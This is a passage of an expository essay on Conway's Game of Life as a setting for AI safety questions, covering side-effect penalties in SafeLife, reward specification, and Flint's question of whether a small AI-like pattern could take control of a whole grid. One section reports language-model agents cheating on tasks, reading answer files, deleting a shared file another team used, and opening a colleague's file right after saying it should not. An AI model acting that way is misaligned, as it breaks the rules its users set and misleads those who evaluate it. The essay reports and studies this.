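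| Task | AUP's reward against the plain agent's | AUP's side effects against the plain agent's | Penalty for changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill blue squares, few green cells | Higher | 28% | Also low damage, but less reward than AUP |
| Fill blue squares, more green cells | Lower | 63% | Less damage than AUP, but less reward |
| Fill blue squares, with spawners | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |
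| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% | Much less damage than AUP, but less reward |

The spawner task is the most impressive result, because the simpler penalty failed there. A penalty can't improve the ordinary reward of an agent that already plays perfectly, so the extra 11 per cent must come from how the agent learned. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent towards useful behaviour.

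The researchers scored the agents on the same boards they had trained on, typically eight at a time, and not on SafeLife's 100 test levels. Side effects tended to rise with the number of boards in the first task, although AUP still did less damage than the plain agent every time. In those runs, AUP with its usual settings left just over half of the plain agent's side effects, a much weaker result than the 28 per cent in the table. Using four or eight extra rewards instead of one gave surprising results that the researchers couldn't explain. When λ was large enough, the agent stopped moving.

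They think one arbitrary reward can be enough because destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve. That is plausible in SafeLife, where the agent can do less on a wrecked board. But the penalty would not apply to a harm that left the agent's abilities unchanged, however much people cared about it.

### Rewards for making something worthwhile

SafeLife's designers decided which patterns the agent should preserve. In 2020, someone planning a similar environment asked on LessWrong what reward would make an agent create something worthwhile in Life. They also asked what flourishing would mean if each cell stood for a person, a family or a planet.

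The obvious rewards fail because simple, repetitive patterns can score well on them. If the reward is the number of live cells, Gosper's gun can raise it without limit by sending a line of gliders into empty space. If it is the density of live cells, the agent could fill the board with stripes, alternating endless rows of live and dead cells. Each live cell has two live neighbours and survives, and each dead cell has six and stays dead, so half the board is live and the pattern never changes. A penalty for cells that never change would rule out the stripes but not an oscillator that repeats every 177 generations.

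Some people suggested rewarding the number of different states a finite board goes through before it repeats. This excludes short loops, but a machine that only counts upwards would also score well. Another proposal was to award points for patterns on a hand-written list of good ones, based on how many of each there are and how long they last. The proposer saw that an agent might fill the board with copies, and later suggested giving less credit for each extra copy. The questioner objected that a fixed list would leave the agent no room to discover anything new.

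These were guesses about what an agent would do, not experiments. They show how each correction has to add another fact about what people like, as in Arbital's example of worthwhile happiness. One participant expected this, arguing that flourishing can't be specified simply in the real world, so we shouldn't expect to specify it simply in Life either.

### How often current agents cheat

SafeLife's results are now dated because its agents were small networks trained from scratch on a single game, while today's agents are language models that start with a lot of information about what people want.

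In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models in small grid worlds that, like SafeLife, have a visible reward and a separate safety score. In one world, every model preferred a short path through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present, which looks more like indifference than an attempt to avoid being caught. But the prompts described neither the goal nor the hazard, so the models may not have understood them. In another world, a model got a high safety score for not resisting shutdown, but only because it mistook the shutdown tile for something to collect.

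The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. He also describes an agent that was asked to free space in a shared store and deleted a large file another team was still using, a case very similar to the broken green patterns in SafeLife.

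Cheating rates are higher when testers deliberately put a way to cheat within reach. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with hard tasks. In one, an agent had to work out where a photograph was taken, and a file on the same computer contained the answer. Overall rates in September 2026 ranged from 11.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7. The rates depend heavily on the set-up. One model's average rose from 41.6 to 96.6 per cent when it ran in general-purpose software instead of its maker's own.

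Some of this behaviour goes beyond anything in SafeLife. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action. A SafeLife agent could not knowingly break such a rule because it had no way to represent one.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. The institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests attempted it at least some of the time. When asked about what they had done, the models called it wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

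## Whether a small pattern could take control of the whole grid

SafeLife's agent can create or remove a live cell beside it, which nothing inside Life can do. A machine made of Life's cells can affect distant cells only by sending out gliders and other patterns, and patterns from outside can damage it. In the LessWrong essay *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) asked how far such a machine could extend its influence.

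### The control question

Flint imagines a square grid 10^30 cells wide. A designer chooses the state of every cell in a square 10^20 cells wide in the top left corner. Coin tosses set all the other cells, and the designer must choose without seeing the results. The control question is whether any choice for the corner would make the whole grid look like a giant smiley face after 10^60 generations.

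The corner covers only one part in 10^20 of the grid. If the answer is yes, the cells in the corner can determine what happens to the whole grid, while all the other cells have little effect on the outcome.

Universal constructors could do this on an empty grid, so the difficulty lies in the random cells. By Cornu and Hilhorst's formula, these would settle into ash before a glider leaving the corner had moved 60,000 cells, so the machine would meet ash nearly everywhere. It would have to clear away objects whose positions were not specified in advance, then draw the face in the cleared space. It would also have to work in many places at once, because 10^60 generations for 10^60 cells leaves a single machine only one generation per cell.

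Flint revised the question after readers found easy reasons for answering no. Richard Kennaway pointed out that the random part might be empty except for a copy of the designer's pattern in the opposite corner, turned by 180 degrees. The whole grid would then look the same after a half turn. Because Life's rule works the same way in all directions, every later generation would keep that symmetry, so the grid could never show a smiley face, which lacks it. Charlie Steiner objected more generally that another part of the grid might contain an equally capable machine built to draw a frowning face, and the two couldn't both succeed.

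No pattern can therefore succeed against every filling of the grid, so Flint asked for success against at least 99 per cent of them. An appendix to the essay suggests a threshold of 1 per cent instead. Oscar Cunningham thought that the vast majority of fillings would contain no rival, which fits the earlier estimate that only small patterns arise by chance.

The choice between 99 and 1 per cent makes surprisingly little difference. Suppose that a certain accident would ruin the whole picture wherever it happened, and that it has the same small chance p at each of the 10^60 places on the grid. The picture then survives with a probability of about

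e^(−p × 10^60)

For this to be 99 per cent, p has to be about 10^−62, and even for 1 per cent it has to be about 4.6 × 10^−60. In either case, the machine must cope with practically every small object that random cells can produce, or at least keep the damage local.

### Why the target has to be simple

The designer can't produce every picture. Life can never produce a Garden of Eden after the start, so Flint asks only for a final state close to the target. The corner also has only 2^(10^40) possible states, while the whole grid has 2^(10^60). For any given filling of the rest of the grid, each choice for the corner leads to exactly one final state, so the designer can reach at most 2^(10^40) final states.

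Accepting close matches doesn't change this much. For any state of the grid, roughly 2^(0.08 × 10^60) states differ from it in at most 1 per cent of the cells. Even if each choice for the corner came that close to a different set of targets, the designer could approximate only about 2^(0.08 × 10^60 + 10^40) targets, a vanishingly small share of all the possible pictures. Flint therefore also requires a target with a low Kolmogorov complexity, such as a smiley face. The counting argument doesn't rule out simple targets, but it doesn't show that any can be reached.

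### Whether the pattern would have to be intelligent

Flint suggests that the designer could build an AI system in the corner. It would gather information about the ash through some kind of sensor, form hypotheses and act on them until the grid showed the face. Life can run the necessary program if someone can write it, but the system would also have to sense, move and grow while gliders hit it.

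From this, Flint hypothesizes that in our own physics as well as Life's, any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through "perception, cognition, and action that are recognizably AI-like". Flint counts a pattern as controlling a region only if it could arrange the region into an arbitrary simple shape, which rules out an exploding star, even though it affects a huge region. Most things, such as chairs and glider guns, have no tendency to take control in this sense. Flint treats the possibility of AI, like that of a nuclear chain reaction, as a basic fact about a world's physics that matters more than the details of any one machine.

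If the hypothesis is true, influence could serve as a definition of AI. Researchers usually measure intelligence by how an agent responds to what it observes. A pattern in Life has no clear boundary where observations enter and actions leave, but researchers can in principle compare its size with that of the region it ends up shaping.

The main objection is that a fixed machine might do the job without thinking. A commenter called itaibn0 argued that ash is statistically the same everywhere, so a method that clears it in one place should work across the grid. Finding the method might take great intelligence, but the designer could then build it into the starting pattern. The commenter called the ingenuity needed to design a machine its "outer intelligence" and the machine's own ability to deal with new situations its "inner intelligence". Flint's hypothesis is about inner intelligence, and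 a machine for clearing ash might need very little of it.

Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet a small device that rearranged the cosmos would seem to need something like AI. He asked what made the two worlds different if an unintelligent pattern could do the equivalent in Life. The commenter answered that our universe is even only on the largest scales. On smaller scales it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is valuable because it can deal with such variety. Ash has small debris and a uniform large-scale density, with little structure in between.

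Other commenters sketched machines of this kind. Gurkenglas proposed sealing off the corner with walls, waiting 10^40 generations, and then sending out ships that cover the ash in gliders. Repeating this 10^10 times should leave only a few common kinds of object, which further ships could identify and dismantle. The machine would follow programmed responses, more like a computer-controlled opponent in a video game than a general intelligence. Cunningham thought the sensors would be a problem because a ship that hits something unexpected makes more debris. In a comment on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Donald Hobson imagined a moving wall that destroys nearly everything in its path, followed by crude self-copying machines. Each machine would track its position and switch itself on or off to form part of the face.

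Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, said the essay relied on "a sleight of hand". He argued that the random surroundings that make the face hard to draw also make it hard to keep an AI system running. Anyone who could build a system stable enough to survive them could probably build a much simpler one that drew the face. He added that trees and bacteria also started small and have radically reshaped the Earth, and asked whether they count as AI-like.

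Flint accepted the examples. Trees, bacteria, humans and future AI systems all start small and grow in influence, unlike rocks, armchairs and current self-driving cars. Flint had even considered calling the idea "the life hypothesis". Ngo answered that some of these things are intelligent and some aren't, and that such an unusual definition of AI would cause confusion.

This reply saves the hypothesis by making it much weaker. If bacteria are AI-like, then a self-copying machine that clears ash by a fixed routine probably is too, and the hypothesis no longer implies that control requires thought. The original hypothesis would be false in Life if such a machine worked. It would gain support only if clearing ash were possible but every fixed routine failed.

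Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, suggested a better test. The designer of the corner knows Life's rule and that coin tosses set the other cells, so the pattern has nothing important left to learn. Kosoy would count something as AI if it also had to discover the rule, or find regularities in the starting state that were not built into it.

### Whether anything in Life is robust enough

All these proposals assume that some machine can survive contact with a random grid. A commenter called JBlack strongly expected that none could, and thought that other rules probably allow much less fragile computers. Nobody has built a wall in Life that stops everything. An eater absorbs gliders only if they arrive in certain positions, and a single glider can break even a patch of kynnös.

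Another commenter, chasmani, doubted that a machine could defend itself even with sensors, because information about an approaching glider travels no faster than the glider, leaving no time to build a defence. Flint replied that signals in a brain are far slower than light, yet people learn about the world from light and act on what they learn. Photons would also disrupt a computer made of a few atoms, but people build computers much larger than that. Designers in Life tend to think about single cells because they have no larger building blocks.

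The comparison shows that slow signals needn't be fatal, but size alone won't protect a machine in Life. A single glider can stop a computer in Life, whereas a brick survives being hit by a photon. A larger machine is safer only if it has spare parts and can repair itself faster than the damage spreads. Nobody has shown how to build such a machine in Life or proved that it's impossible.

A buffer around the machine is easier to imagine. Cunningham suggested a border a million cells thick, scattered with blocks at a density of 0.1 per cent. According to a participant in the ConwayLife forum thread *Life inside the game of life*, a glider that hits a single block never produces another glider. Most such collisions move or destroy the block, so the border would wear away, but it could absorb many stray gliders first. The corner in Flint's question is easily large enough for such a border.

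### Firing gliders into ash

Years before Flint's essay, enthusiasts had begun testing whether gliders can clear ash. The ConwayLife thread began when itaibn disturbed a large pattern full of glider guns. The debris destroyed most of the guns, but one survived, and its gliders eventually cut a path through the debris to open space. This suggested a machine that could clear a narrow path and then build something at the far end.

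By January 2015 itaibn had tested the idea with a script that filled a long diagonal strip at random, let it settle and then fired gliders into it along a single lane. The path grew longer on average when a glider arrived every 200 or 1,000 generations, and in some runs it reached 10,000 cells, but it didn't seem to grow when one arrived every 30 or 100 generations. At the 200-generation rate, each extra cell of path took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 generations.

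At that speed, one gun would need about 4 × 10^33 generations to cut a lane across Flint's grid, which is well within the limit. But an eater in the lane can absorb every glider that arrives. So can some more common objects, such as the beacon, an oscillator that can absorb any stream with a fixed period, although an irregular stream should destroy it. Gliders can also build "crystals", regular structures that grow back towards the gun. In these tests, the crystals that formed in front of slow streams often broke up again. The results varied a lot from run to run, and itaibn did no statistical tests on them.

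Building needs more than a narrow lane, and wider paths were much harder to clear. Firing 1,000 gliders along one lane, then 1,000 along a lane one cell over, looked promising but failed in further tests. In 2021 Cunningham tried firing gliders slowly along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would destroy more ash than it made. Instead, a "stalagmite" of new ash grew towards the source of the gliders. Another commenter on Flint's essay had seen the same thing with glider guns.

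The thread also contains a plan for clearing a whole building site. The machine would set off a small reaction, called a spark, next to each place that had to be empty. In empty space the spark would send back a glider. If no glider came back, the machine would resume clearing and then retest every place from the beginning. A spark that hit a rare object might cause a large explosion, but this would usually leave common debris, which the next spark could handle.

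The participant who proposed this thought it would probably fail, because the explosions might keep forcing the machine to start again. But the machine wouldn't have to succeed every time. If a failed attempt destroys the machine and a successful one leaves two, the number of machines grows on average when more than half of the attempts succeed. That is much easier than avoiding every fatal accident on the grid, although the surviving machines would still have to clear up after the failures before they could finish the face.

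The plan also shows that clearing might take very little intelligence. The machine checks whether a glider has come back and acts on the result. This is perception and action in Flint's sense, but it involves only about as much cognition as a thermostat has.

Dave Greene, who built the 2013 replicator, wrote in a comment on Flint's essay that enthusiasts had made significant progress by October 2021. The technology for clearing ash wasn't "entirely proven yet", but a workable method looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. Greene expected it to fail sometimes, but thought it might clear large areas of settled ash reliably enough for a very slow machine to draw Flint's face more than 99 per cent of the time.

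The search was still going on in the summer of 2026. According to *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, another ConwayLife thread, an enthusiast called PK22 was looking for groups of spaceships that clear ash. PK22 found a reaction in which a single block absorbs two spaceships of different sizes, and other members competed to build the smallest oscillator that used it. The reaction counts against using that pair to clear ash, because blocks are among the most common objects in ash. The control question therefore still appears to be open. Greene's report is a reason to lean towards yes, but an expert's optimism about a method is much weaker evidence than a working machine would be.

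### Changing a region whatever it contains

Kosoy thought Life was a poor setting for such questions and pointed to a property called physical universality. Dominik Janzing defined it in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?* in 2010. In a physically universal automaton, a designer who controls all the cells outside a finite region can make the region undergo any transformation, without knowing what it contains.

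More exactly, let X be the region and let f be a function that assigns a new content to each possible content of X. The designer has to find one setting φ of the outside cells and one time T that work for every content x:

x inside X, with φ outside → f(x) inside X after T generations

In *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, Aaronson gives the example of a 1,000-by-1,000 square of cells in which every live cell must become dead and every dead cell must become live. The machine must read the square, work out the result and write it back, without relying on the cells being arranged as gliders or any other code.

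Life fails this test. A lone live cell deep inside an otherwise empty square dies and leaves nothing behind, so no machine outside can make that square develop differently from an empty one. Life also has patterns, such as Banks's rectangle, that no machine can build in the region.

A physically universal rule must therefore be reversible, meaning that different states of the grid never lead to the same next state. But reversibility isn't enough. Schaeffer (2014) explains in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* that Norman Margolus's reversible automaton can compute but allows walls that nothing can penetrate or move. A machine outside such a wall can't read what is behind it.

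Luke Schaeffer, then a doctoral student in Aaronson's group, constructed the first automaton proved to be physically universal. Its grid is divided into two-by-two blocks, and the division shifts diagonally by one cell after each step. At each step, diagonally opposite cells in a block swap states, unless exactly three of the block's cells are live, in which case the block stays the same. A lone live cell therefore travels along a diagonal for ever, like a particle, while three that meet in one block turn back.

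The proof uses the fact that particles always escape from a finite square:

1. The particles in the square spread out and leave in four groups, at places the designer can work out in advance.
2. Other particles, which the designer has placed outside, intercept them and record which places had a particle and which didn't.
3. A circuit made of particles uses this record to run the automaton backwards and recover the original contents of the square. It then applies f.
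4. The circuit runs the automaton backwards again, this time from the desired result, to find out which particles to send in. They converge on the square and produce that result at time T.

Schaeffer's automaton gives a machine far more power over a region than Life does, but only if the designer controls everything around it. Aaronson adds that the construction is "wildly sensitive to the tiniest amount of noise", so it would be no use in random surroundings.

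The answer to Flint's question is no for every reversible rule with two states per cell. Once the designer has chosen the corner pattern, the rest of the grid can start in 2^(10^60 − 10^40) ways, and under a reversible rule these all lead to different final states. Only about 2^(0.08 × 10^60) states match the face in at least 99 per cent of their cells, so nearly all the starting states must lead to something else, whatever pattern is in the corner. Physical universality requires reversibility, so the answer is also no for any physically universal rule with two states per cell.

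Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the same problem in the discussion of Flint's essay. The known laws of physics are reversible, so in our world such a task is possible only if the surroundings meet some condition, such as being mostly empty. Another commenter explained that putting one part of a reversible world into a known state requires scrambling another part, which serves as fuel. Life doesn't require this, because it can erase debris without leaving any record of it. Flint agreed that this was a real difference. A machine that took over Life's grid would therefore be weak evidence that a similar one could take over part of our universe, where it would have to find fuel in addition to clearing space.

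### Why Turing completeness doesn't settle the question

A pattern that can run any program for controlling the grid may still be unable to detect its surroundings, change them, or survive long enough to try. Aaronson describes the possible result as a universe of "eggheaded nerds" who can search for mathematical counterexamples but can't shelter from, or even detect, a hail of live cells.

| Property | What the designer sets | What is unknown | What has to happen | Whether Life has it |
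|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing completeness | The whole grid | Nothing | A readable answer appears | Yes |
| Universal construction | The whole grid | Nothing | The machine builds the pattern described | Yes, for patterns that gliders can build |
| Physical universality | Everything outside a finite region | The region's contents | The region changes in any way the designer chooses | No |
| Control in Flint's sense | One small corner | Everything else | One simple picture covers the grid | Unknown |

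Schaeffer's automaton is physically universal but not Turing complete from a finite start, the reverse of Life. A finite number of particles in it always ends up as four clouds that move away from each other forever. The particles can work through any fixed circuit first, but they can't carry on an unlimited computation as a finite pattern in Life can.

A cellular automaton can be Turing complete and still be unable to sustain any non-trivial self-copying. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed one in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*. Greene's replicator shows that Life does allow self-copying, so Life has more of what a controlling pattern would need than Turing completeness alone provides. But the replicator works on an empty grid, and whether a pattern could take control of the whole grid depends on whether anything like the replicator can clear space for itself.
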